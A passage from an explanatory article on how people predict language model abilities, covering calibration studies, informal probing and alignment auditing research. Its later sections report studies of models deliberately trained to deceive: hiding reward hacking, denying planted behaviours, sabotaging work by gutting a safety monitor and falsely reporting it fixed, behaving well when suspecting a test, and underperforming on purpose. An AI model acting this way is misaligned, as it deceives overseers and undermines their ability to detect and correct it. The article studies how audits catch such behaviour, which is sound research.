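Trusting a model that turns out to be right earns points, and doubting one that turns out to be wrong earns α times as many. This weighting matches a situation where a mistake does α times as much harm as a correct answer does good, so a careful user should rely on the model only when they are at least α / (1 + α) sure that it is right. This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows five of the eight models.

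| Threshold for relying on the model | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

When mistakes are penalised no more than correct answers are rewarded, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scores highest. At the 99% threshold it scores lowest, and Alpaca, a small model, scores highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This may be because a stronger model gets more of the first questions right, and each correct answer raises people's expectations for other questions, including those it will fail.

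This is the paper's best-known finding, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT-4 still scores highest at the 90% threshold, where a mistake loses nine times what a correct answer gains. At 99%, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs, and at this threshold they depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, which are a minority for a strong model, so a gap this small could well be chance. A second scoring method in the paper's appendix also ranks GPT-4 last at 99%, but first at 95%.

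The beliefs in this comparison are also BERT's estimates, not responses from people who had used these models. The estimates depend only on the two questions and whether the first answer was right, so they can't reflect differences in how GPT-4's and Alpaca's answers read. Fluent writing may make people more trusting, just as explanations can raise confidence without much effect on accuracy. In that case, the problem with larger models could be worse than the table suggests, though it could be milder if people notice hesitation or confusion in an answer.

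The comparison shows fairly clearly that people's estimated doubt about the questions a model failed was too low for all eight models, and similar across them. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity, the marginal propensity to consume, but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also tracked which position one footballer ended up in after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identically worded question about her teammate. In both cases, survey respondents who had seen the correct answer to the first question became more confident that the model would get the second one right.

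### Easy for people, easy for AI?

These inferences would be sound if they were about a person. A student who can calculate a marginal propensity to consume can almost certainly add and subtract. Vafa and colleagues tested such inferences on a small scale, with school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents saw one answer from either a person or a language model and predicted whether the same source would answer another question correctly. Their predictions were more accurate for people. People were also right more often when respondents were more confident that they would be, but this relationship was less clear for language models.

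In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) attribute the inferences people draw from a model's answers to "human projection". People assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and that performance reflects a single underlying ability. They therefore take failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability and success on a hard one as a sign of high ability. Examiners make the same assumptions when they mark standardised tests, and the assumptions work well for human candidates.

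To see whether people apply these assumptions to AI, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 and to adults recruited online. The adults got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans, including the problems that nearly all the adults solved.

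Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's answers, with a small payment for accuracy. On average, they gave it an 80% chance of answering correctly, which almost exactly matched its results. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the problems people find easiest and 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT did no better on the easy problems than on the hard ones. A separate group of 222 predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from about 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest. Among those in this group who were most optimistic about people, estimates fell at nearly the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT, which suggests that people pictured ChatGPT as an unusually good student.

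The participants estimated ChatGPT's overall success rate well but were mostly wrong about which problems it would fail. If its success rate is 82% on every problem, an evaluator who knows only the benchmark score and forecasts 82% each time has an expected Brier score of about 0.148. An evaluator whose forecasts fall evenly from 90% to 65% scores about 0.155, which is slightly worse. The difference comes entirely from adjusting the benchmark score for beliefs about difficulty. Many individual forecasts were much more extreme than these averages, and 43% were exactly 100%.

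How hard a problem was for humans also affected what people learned from ChatGPT's answers. Dreyfuss and Raux showed each participant one of ChatGPT's results and asked them to reconsider a prediction about a different, hard problem. Correct answers to hard problems raised expectations more than correct answers to easy ones, by about 13 percentage points according to the fitted trend. Wrong answers to easy problems lowered expectations more than wrong answers to hard ones, by about 5 points. Since ChatGPT's success didn't depend on how hard problems were for humans, neither distinction was evidence of how well it would perform.

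*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared the errors of several families of models with how difficult people expected the tasks to be. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, says in a Universitat Politècnica de València press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that the models' performance does not match people's perception of task difficulty. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who was not part of the team, wrote in a summary for Science Media Centre Spain that larger and more extensively trained models tend to do better on difficult tasks but become less reliable on simple ones, and tend to give plausible wrong answers where they might have declined to answer.

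Without those refusals, evaluators find it harder to see where a model's knowledge ends, because a plausible wrong answer looks like a success to anyone who can't check it. Someone who generalises from such an answer starts from a false observation. The experiments by Vafa's and Dreyfuss's teams avoided this problem by telling participants whether each answer was correct. Ordinary users often have to judge that for themselves. In the version of the press release distributed by AlphaGalileo, Schellaert warned that people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong answers.

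How difficult people find a task can sometimes help predict whether a model will succeed at it. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and asked human experts how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. Models were right more often on the predictions that experts considered easier and more feasible, and the experts' ratings predicted the models' success much more reliably than the models' own ratings did. The reason may be that the available information doesn't settle the outcome of some experiments, which would make them hard to predict for people and models alike. A school arithmetic problem, by contrast, contains everything needed to solve it, so its difficulty depends more on who is solving it. Evaluators who use human difficulty to predict a model's failures should therefore first check, on existing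 results, whether the two are related for that kind of task.

### Learning from many answers

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people correct a wrong assumption about an AI after seeing enough of its results. They used two sets of mathematics problems, one that people found easy and one that people found hard. People succeeded 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants chose 60 times whether to assign a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. They then chose who should handle a final batch of ten problems of each type.

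The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems, but someone who thinks in terms of a single ability will find this hard to accept. They will reason that if the AI beats people on hard problems, it must be more able and should beat them on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI in two ways. When it looked like a typical chatbot, with a name and text that appeared as if someone were typing it, 34% of participants ended up assigning it everything and 55% found the best policy. When it was a nameless "black box", 15% assigned it everything and 73% found the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The mistake also made a fairly small difference to the expected score. With ten problems of each type, using the AI for everything would yield about 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with about 14.4 under the best policy.

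In a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people also judge an AI by how human its mistakes seem. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of the chatbot's useless answers. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, comparable to being asked which brand of car seat to buy and explaining where to install one. The other group saw stranger mistakes, comparable to being asked the same question and recommending baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% further among those who saw the strange mistakes, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the other group. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the difference can't reflect its quality.

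*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied 240 people who each made 30 decisions while using an AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's answers were scripted to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants revised their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for learning from evidence, requires. For example, if the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, they would typically lower it only to about 70%.

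Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If their estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, because they expect a rational user to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since real models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which is why BenchPress can predict a missing score from a few known ones. A person who has found a model good at grammar therefore has some reason to expect more of it at travel planning. The experiment can't show how much more, because the researchers set the AI's accuracy on each task themselves.

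The carry-over need not conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers change nothing. A single answer to an unrelated question is weak evidence that people may reasonably ignore, but a long run of answers gives them a general impression of the system. An evaluator who has spent a morning watching a model do well on one kind of task will probably bring some of that impression to the next kind, whether or not it applies.

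### Forecasting GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players state the probability that GPT-4 will answer each of 28 questions correctly, without seeing any sample answers first. The questions range from naming the capital of France to choosing the best move in noughts and crosses. Its creator, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, had noticed that many people speak confidently about what language models can't do without knowing what current ones can do.

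The game scores players by log loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability the player gave to what actually happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. A player who says 50% every time scores 0.69, and one who gives a 0.1% chance to what happens scores 6.9 on that question. Carlini publishes players' average loss for each of the 28 questions. The mean of these averages is about 1.40, twice what players would have scored by always answering 50%. Their average loss was below 0.69 on only two questions, the capital of France and a standard calculus problem.

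Log loss penalizes misplaced certainty very heavily, so the players' poor average does not mean they knew nothing about GPT-4. Someone who always gave 99.9% to one outcome and was right four times in five would have an average loss of 1.38, about the same as the players'. Their Brier score would be 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The published averages therefore show that players were badly overconfident, but not how often they were on the right side of 50%. The questions may also be harder to predict than most, since Carlini asks players to send in ones that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. And people playing a free online game have less reason to be careful than an auditor does.

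### Newer models

Carlini warns visitors that the game tests the 2023 launch version of GPT-4 and that later models probably behave very differently. The same caution applies to the other experiments. GPT-4 was the most capable model that Vafa and colleagues tested, Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5 for their mathematics problems, and the AI in the 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues was a script. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Vafa and colleagues' comparison using models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the most capable models still perform worst when mistakes have serious consequences.

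The underlying mismatch seems to have outlasted those models, though the evidence is mostly individual examples. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of cases, which they describe as anecdotal, of four later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still showing problems such as failing tasks that people find easy. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from a Japanese quiz, where 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" and GPT-4o often answered "torch". *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines the use of language models as stand-ins for people in behavioural research, warns that when a model's responses resemble human ones, researchers, too, may expect its performance to generalise to related tasks as a person's would.

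Newer models fail fewer questions of the kind found in these surveys, so a user who expects success every time will be right more often. But trusting a model with everything benefits the user only if its error rate is below 1 / (1 + α). If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (α = 99), the model must make fewer than one error in 100 answers. A model that is right 98% of the time would still do more harm than good to a user who trusted it completely, and that user would have to watch about 50 answers, on average, before seeing a mistake.

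People in these experiments could learn only from the answers the researchers showed them. A user who could ask Model B anything could have discovered its weakness with one question about single-variable calculus, provided they had some reason to suspect it.

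## What do people learn by probing a model freely?

In open-ended probing, the evaluator chooses each new prompt based on the model's earlier answers. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot to add up an invoice and gets a wrong total. The invoice was long and its prices were in pounds and pence, so either feature might have caused the error. She tries a short invoice with pence, which the chatbot adds correctly, and a long one in whole pounds, which it gets wrong. She now suspects that length is the problem and tries to prove herself wrong. When she asks for a running total after each line, the chatbot adds a long invoice correctly. After four prompts, she has a general rule she can apply to invoices she hasn't tried, which is that the chatbot fails on long ones unless it writes out running totals.

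Choosing prompts this way can save a lot of testing. If the chatbot always succeeds up to some length between 1 and 64 lines and always fails beyond it, she can find the limit with six more invoices by halving the remaining range each time. A fixed test would need about 64 items to find the limit as precisely, and most of them would be far from it.

Probing can also uncover behaviour that no test-maker thought of. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a model to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. A fixed test of feedback would miss this unless one of its items came from a user who claimed to work at Anthropic. An AI investigator with an ordinary chat interface rarely noticed it. It did much better with a tool that made the model write users' messages instead of replies, because many of these imaginary users said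 they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### How much a few answers can show

The bookkeeper's rule is based on four answers, any of which might have been different on a second try. Even if she had seen ten correct totals in a row, the chatbot's true error rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). She would need about 300 correct answers in a row to lower that limit to 1%.

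The share of failures she sees is also a poor estimate of how often the chatbot will fail in ordinary work, because once she suspects that long invoices cause errors, she will send more of them. She might see 12 errors in 20 prompts from a chatbot that would make one error a week in her office.

Memory can further distort a tester's impression of a model, since odd answers are easier to remember than routine ones. A tester who keeps no record may recall three invented references, forget 47 sound ones, and report that the model often makes things up. A leading prompt can also produce the behaviour that the tester suspects. If she asks a chatbot whether it is afraid of being switched off, a fearful reply may only reflect the suggestion in her question. She would learn more from prompts that don't mention the fear but give the chatbot a chance to act on it.

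### Why practitioners run their own tests

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. They all used scores to compare models, for example to check whether a new version had got worse. A bad score usually carried more weight than a good one, which rarely settled whether a model was ready for release. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

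Scores were most often sufficient in academic research, where a higher score was the goal. One team leader said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy jobs had to decide whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and they couldn't tell that from knowing it was better than another model. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health.

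These practitioners turned to their own tests mainly because public benchmarks differed too much from how people would use the model. A medical AI researcher had found that results on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over well to clinical settings. A developer of safety tests had to check models against his company's policy, which no public benchmark covers. Many participants built internal benchmarks, which are still fixed tests but have more relevant items.

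Others preferred to look at the model's output themselves. A chief technology officer said his company ran no automated tests because the changes that improved its product were often too subtle for such tests to detect. One participant was satisfied with speech recognition benchmarks, where the usual measure, the share of words the system gets wrong, is close to what users care about. He still wanted speakers of each language to spend a couple of hours trying to break the model. A policy researcher valued informal testing because it would still work on future kinds of model, when most of today's benchmarks will probably be out of use.

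The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners find useful, though Hardy and colleagues interviewed only 19 people and recruited some of them through their own networks. They didn't check whether participants' own tests had led to better decisions. Participants also said that hiring people to evaluate models was expensive, so developers did most of the manual testing, and they may not use a model the way their customers do.

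*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", or judging a model informally with one's own prompts. It found that 82% had done this, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. Most respondents (92%) judged answers by whether they were correct, while 59% considered clarity and 41% considered how well the answers fitted into their work.

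The volunteers responded to posts on sites such as X and Reddit. Almost all used AI every day and nearly half were AI specialists, so the percentages can't be applied to users in general. It is also unclear what the 86% figure means for benchmarks, because the survey can't show why a model feels different from its scores. The scores may have missed something, or the user may have formed an impression from a few unusual answers.

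### What personal prompts reveal

Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of language models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news sites to see what informal tests consist of. Each named a specific model, described at least one concrete test and gave a personal judgement of the result. The researchers used language models to extract the individual tests, then checked them. In one example, a reviewer asked two models to explain a concept to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking, and praised one answer as clear and the other as detailed and methodical. The researchers chose the 40 comparisons for variety, so the collection doesn't show how common each kind of test is.

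Reviewers adapted both the question and the standard for judging the answer, whereas a fixed benchmark holds both constant. They varied the task, the background they supplied, how much they left vague and how strictly they limited the format. They judged answers by criteria such as tone, mental effort, consistency between runs, and whether they had to struggle to get what they wanted.

Itzhak and colleagues then built an automated version of the process for programming problems:

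1. A language model turns a short description of a user, such as a student with limited Python experience, into a list of preferences.
2. A language model rewrites benchmark problems as that user might have asked them, keeping the underlying task the same.
3. Two models answer each problem. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise, other language models decide which answer suits the user better.

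For comparison, the researchers also made neutral rewrites, which changed the wording without adding anything about the user. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company, on 100 problems.

| Simulated user | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Personalised prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
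| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Both models solved roughly 94% of the original problems, so the preferences mostly reflect how the models presented their solutions. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers, while GPT-OSS-20B gave long, tutor-like ones. The simulated beginner therefore preferred GPT-OSS-20B until the prompts asked for explanations, which GPT-5.1 then supplied. GPT-5.1 could explain its solutions but usually didn't unless asked, so someone who read only the answers to the original prompts might have concluded that it was bad at teaching.

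There are reasons to be cautious about the 77%. The judges included GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B themselves, although leaving out their votes lowers the figure only to 72%. When a different language model wrote the personalised prompts and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge, the figure fell to 40%. That is still far above the 4% for the original prompts, but it means the simulated beginner preferred GPT-OSS-20B more often than not.

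The researchers also had six graduate students judge some of the answers on behalf of the simulated users. On the original prompts, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the language models 89% of the time. On the personalised prompts, those figures were 40% and 50%. Itzhak and colleagues call the check on personalised prompts inconclusive because it covered only eight comparisons and the students said the long answers were exhausting to read. There is therefore little evidence that people would share the language models' preferences on the personalised prompts, where those preferences changed.

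Even a reliable change in preference wouldn't prove that anyone understood the models better. A user can discover that they prefer GPT-5.1 without learning which problems it fails. The automated version also generates all its prompts before receiving any answers, so it is a personalised fixed test. It leaves out the follow-up questions the bookkeeper used to narrow down her chatbot's weakness. A more direct experiment would let people try two models freely and then ask them to predict the models' answers to new tasks.

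### Searching for a planted behaviour

What people learn by probing an ordinary model is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of what there is to find. Researchers can avoid this problem with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and investigators who haven't been told what the misbehaviour is try to identify it.

Anthropic held such a game in 2025, with four teams of people looking for a model's hidden objective. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to grade answers during training. Anthropic had taught its model to exploit systematic errors in this grading and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Three of the four teams found the objective. With so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate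 anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that auditing games are hard to repeat with human players, who vary in skill and can't replay a game once they know the answer. The researchers therefore built an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. It solved the 2025 game in 13% of runs, or 42% when they pooled the findings of many runs. Pooling helps because a failed run may just have started with unlucky prompts. But when investigators report different suspicions, someone still has to work out which is right.

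*AuditBench* provides many more games. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and making up references about AI safety. They planted each one in four models, using different training methods, which gave 56 models in all. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

The investigator, a small language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under test and give it general instructions, as a person can in a chat program. After writing about 25,000 tokens, or perhaps 19,000 words, it had to name ten behaviours that the tested model might have. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model, both with chat alone and with various extra tools.

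| What the investigator had | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and the best tool that generated varied prompts | 58.0% |

The investigator using only chat easily found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery, but struggled with those that depended on a particular topic or user. For example, some models expressed scepticism about regulating AI only in conversations about specific legislation. With one of these models, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 15 of 16 using tools that generated varied prompts. It apparently recognised the behaviour easily once it saw it, but seldom asked about legislation.

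This suggests that free probing is limited less by how many questions an investigator can ask than by the range of questions they think of. Offering more tools doesn't solve this by itself. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered a simpler version of the best tool, which required the investigator to write its own varied inputs, the investigator did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

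### How investigators go wrong

Reading summaries of earlier conversations made the investigator better at finding one behaviour and worse at finding another. With the summaries, it noticed in 41 of 64 runs, instead of 17, that some models agreed with users who were wrong. But it spotted models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, instead of 60. The earlier conversations mostly concerned sabotage and other high-stakes situations. Investigators who read the summaries asked only about a third as many questions of their own, and in half of these runs they used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. A human evaluator who reads someone else's report before testing a model could easily make the same mistake.

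Leading the model towards a confession also backfired. The honesty tool was meant to make the model's answers more truthful by changing its internal activity, but models often responded by admitting to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating these. A model's statement that it has a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence until the investigator has seen the model act on that goal.

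Investigators sometimes misread good evidence. In one case, the model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who made this mistake would expect the model to give in when a user disagrees, but probably wouldn't expect it to become very enthusiastic by the end of a long, uneventful conversation.

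The success rates also overstate what the investigator knew, because it could make ten guesses. A successful run might contain one correct guess and nine wrong ones, and an evaluator who believed all ten would predict the model's behaviour badly. All 56 models had something planted in them, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would wrongly report something in a normal model.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might do better. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool overall gained most of its advantage on models trained on documents that described their behaviour. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

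### A person who reads the conversations

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester held conversations with the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

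He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about one time in 32.

The automated tester's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations that had scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour. In one, the user asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs, so the program ran but no longer detected anything, and reported that the problem was fixed. The automated tester had flagged most such conversations individually, but they made little difference to an average over thousands. Reducing the results of open-ended probing to a single score can therefore lose the same kind of information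 that a benchmark loses.

Bowman's task was easier than the one in *AuditBench* in one important way, because he knew he was looking for sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one. The sabotaging models also did not try to hide their sabotage, and they misbehaved in some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave him more chances to catch them. His task was unusually hard in another way, because the harmless versions behaved more erratically than the models Anthropic releases, so the sabotaging models stood out less.

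Treutlein and colleagues warn that models might escape detection if their sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or if they recognised an audit and behaved well until it was over. One of their saboteurs wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to harm Anthropic, wondered whether it was being tested, and then refused to do anything wrong. Bowman's team could read that reasoning, but a customer who saw only the refusal would have been reassured. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which prompts and answers alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

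### When probing finds nothing

A search that misses most planted behaviours can't provide much reassurance when it comes up empty. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault. Her method finds such faults 35.5% of the time, as the chat-only investigator did, and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance that the model has a fault is

(0.2 × 0.645) / (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8) ≈ 14%.

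The chance falls to about 10% with a method that finds 58% of faults, but only to 16% with one that finds 22%, the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*.

She also can't be sure which of these rates applies to her model. The researchers planted each behaviour through narrow, deliberate training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues say this could make their models easier to audit than real ones.

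## Do protocols that mix fixed tests with open-ended probing expose gaps in understanding?

A mixed protocol combines a fixed test with open-ended probing. Evaluators might question the model freely after the test, or read its answers instead of only counting the correct ones. This exposes a gap in understanding if it shows that predictions based on the scores were wrong, and it fills the gap if the evaluators' next predictions are better. Finding one strange answer isn't enough to fill the gap, because evaluators may still be unable to predict the next one.

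### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether probing improves predictions as follows:

1. They write a held-out test and split it at random into two halves.
2. They show every evaluator the model's benchmark scores. For each item in one half, the evaluators state the probability that the model will pass.
3. They assign the evaluators at random to two groups. One group probes the model for two hours. The control group spends two hours reading the model's answers to more fixed items.
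4. Everyone makes predictions for the other half of the test, without access to the model.
5. The researchers run the held-out test on the model and compare the Brier scores.

The test needs two halves because evaluators who had already seen the items could paste them into the model while probing. The protocol also needs a control group because practice, or further evidence of any kind, might improve people's predictions the second time.

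The results in the table are invented, for a model that passes 70% of the items. Someone who gives every item a 70% chance of passing would have a Brier score of 0.21. Both groups start slightly better, at 0.20.

| Possible result | Probing group | Control group | Advantage of probing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing helps | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Any extra evidence helps equally | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0 |
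| Probing misleads | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.20 → 0.18 | −0.04 |

The advantage of probing is the probing group's improvement minus the control group's. Without a control group, the top two results would look identical, and researchers might credit probing with a benefit that more fixed items would also have produced. Probing could do harm if, for example, evaluators kept testing one weakness, saw many failures and came to expect failures everywhere.

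If individual improvements had a standard deviation of 0.04, the experiment would need about 28 evaluators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.03. With five in each group, the standard error would be about 0.025, nearly as large as the advantage. The experiment would also need several models, since probing might work well on one and badly on another.

The choice of held-out items could decide the result. Using only items that resemble the benchmark would favour the control group, which would have practised on similar material, while using only items from unusual situations would probably favour the probing group. A fair test would include both kinds and report the scores for each separately.

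The test should also include extra items of any rare kind that matters. Suppose probing reveals that a model always fails on invoices of more than 30 lines, which make up 2% of the test. An evaluator who lowers her predicted chance of success on those items from 70% to 0% improves her Brier score by only 0.02 × 0.49, or about 0.01, even though an accountant would value the discovery highly.

No study with human evaluators seems to have run this full design. The automated vibe tests measured preferences between models, and the planted-behaviour audits had no group working on fixed items. The freshly written scenarios that predicted behaviour poorly did not involve a person choosing follow-up questions. But several other studies contain parts of the design.

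### Matching written summaries to models

Yang and colleagues tested whether written summaries of a model's answers, which they call Report Cards, reveal more about the model than its score does. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each card from a model's answers to 40 questions on one subject, which it read in batches of eight. After each batch, Claude added notes on the model's strengths and weaknesses by subtopic. When the card became too long, it merged the old notes with the new ones. Cards written from all 40 answers at once tended to be too general.

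A finished card has about ten entries. The card for Llama-3-70B in high-school physics, for example, describes a model that understands forces and motion well but is confused about which forces form an action-reaction pair.

In each round of the matching test, a language model, Llama-3.1-405B, received the cards of two models and both models' answers to three new questions. It had to match each card to the right answers. The test included nine models, with 8,640 rounds per topic.

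Yang and colleagues compared the cards with two simpler sources of information. The first was the models' overall scores, used to assign the better answers to the higher-scoring model. The second was a few raw sample answers from each model, which the reader saw instead of the cards. The table shows the share of correct matches, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Topic | Report Cards | Scores only | Sample answers |
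| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-school mathematics | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| College mathematics | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| High-school physics | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Machine learning | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| High-school chemistry | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| High-school world history | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| High-school biology | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AI risk: accepting harmful changes to itself | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
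| AI risk: preferring short-term rewards | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

In the seven academic subjects, the cards improved on the scores by at most three percentage points, and by less than two on average. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the cards, because the score-only method used the answer key to count correct answers, whereas the reader apparently had to judge the answers itself. Even so, the models differed in these subjects mostly in how often they were right, which their scores already showed.

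The cards were much more useful on the two AI risk topics, where they beat the scores by 18 and 20 points. One question is whether the model consents to being reprogrammed to promote medical cannabis for every injury or illness. A score records only how often models agree or refuse, but models also differ in how they do so.

Accuracy on these two topics was even higher with raw sample answers, but largely because the models used characteristic phrases such as "As an AI language model". When Yang and colleagues removed the explanations and left only the chosen options, accuracy fell more with the samples than with the cards, and was then higher with the cards. The cards also had the advantage of summarising 40 answers, while the reader saw at most four samples per model.

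The results depended heavily on which model read the cards. In a smaller comparison on four subjects, Llama-3.1-405B made about 78% of the matches correctly. The much smaller Llama-3-8B, given the same kind of card, made about 45% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The study doesn't show which of the two a human evaluator would resemble.

Eighteen volunteers also gave 230 sets of ratings to short excerpts from the cards, with averages above 4 out of 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. But a language model had picked the excerpts to suit a question and answer the volunteers could already see, and the volunteers made no predictions. Their high ratings are therefore weak evidence that the cards would help anyone predict a model's behaviour.

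One of the examples suggests that these protocols might expose such gaps. Asked to count the ways of choosing three playing cards of different suits, Llama-3-8B multiplied 13 by 12 by 11 to get 1,716, but the correct answer is 8,788. Its Report Card, based on other questions, describes it as struggling with problems of this kind, so a reader could have predicted the mistake. Researchers could properly test whether people can make such predictions by giving them the Report Cards and new questions without the answers.

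### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Evaluators can also learn more from a fixed test by asking the model how it reached its answers. Researchers have done this with puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

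In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave three models 480 test grids from ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around concepts such as "above and below". The models had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged by hand whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

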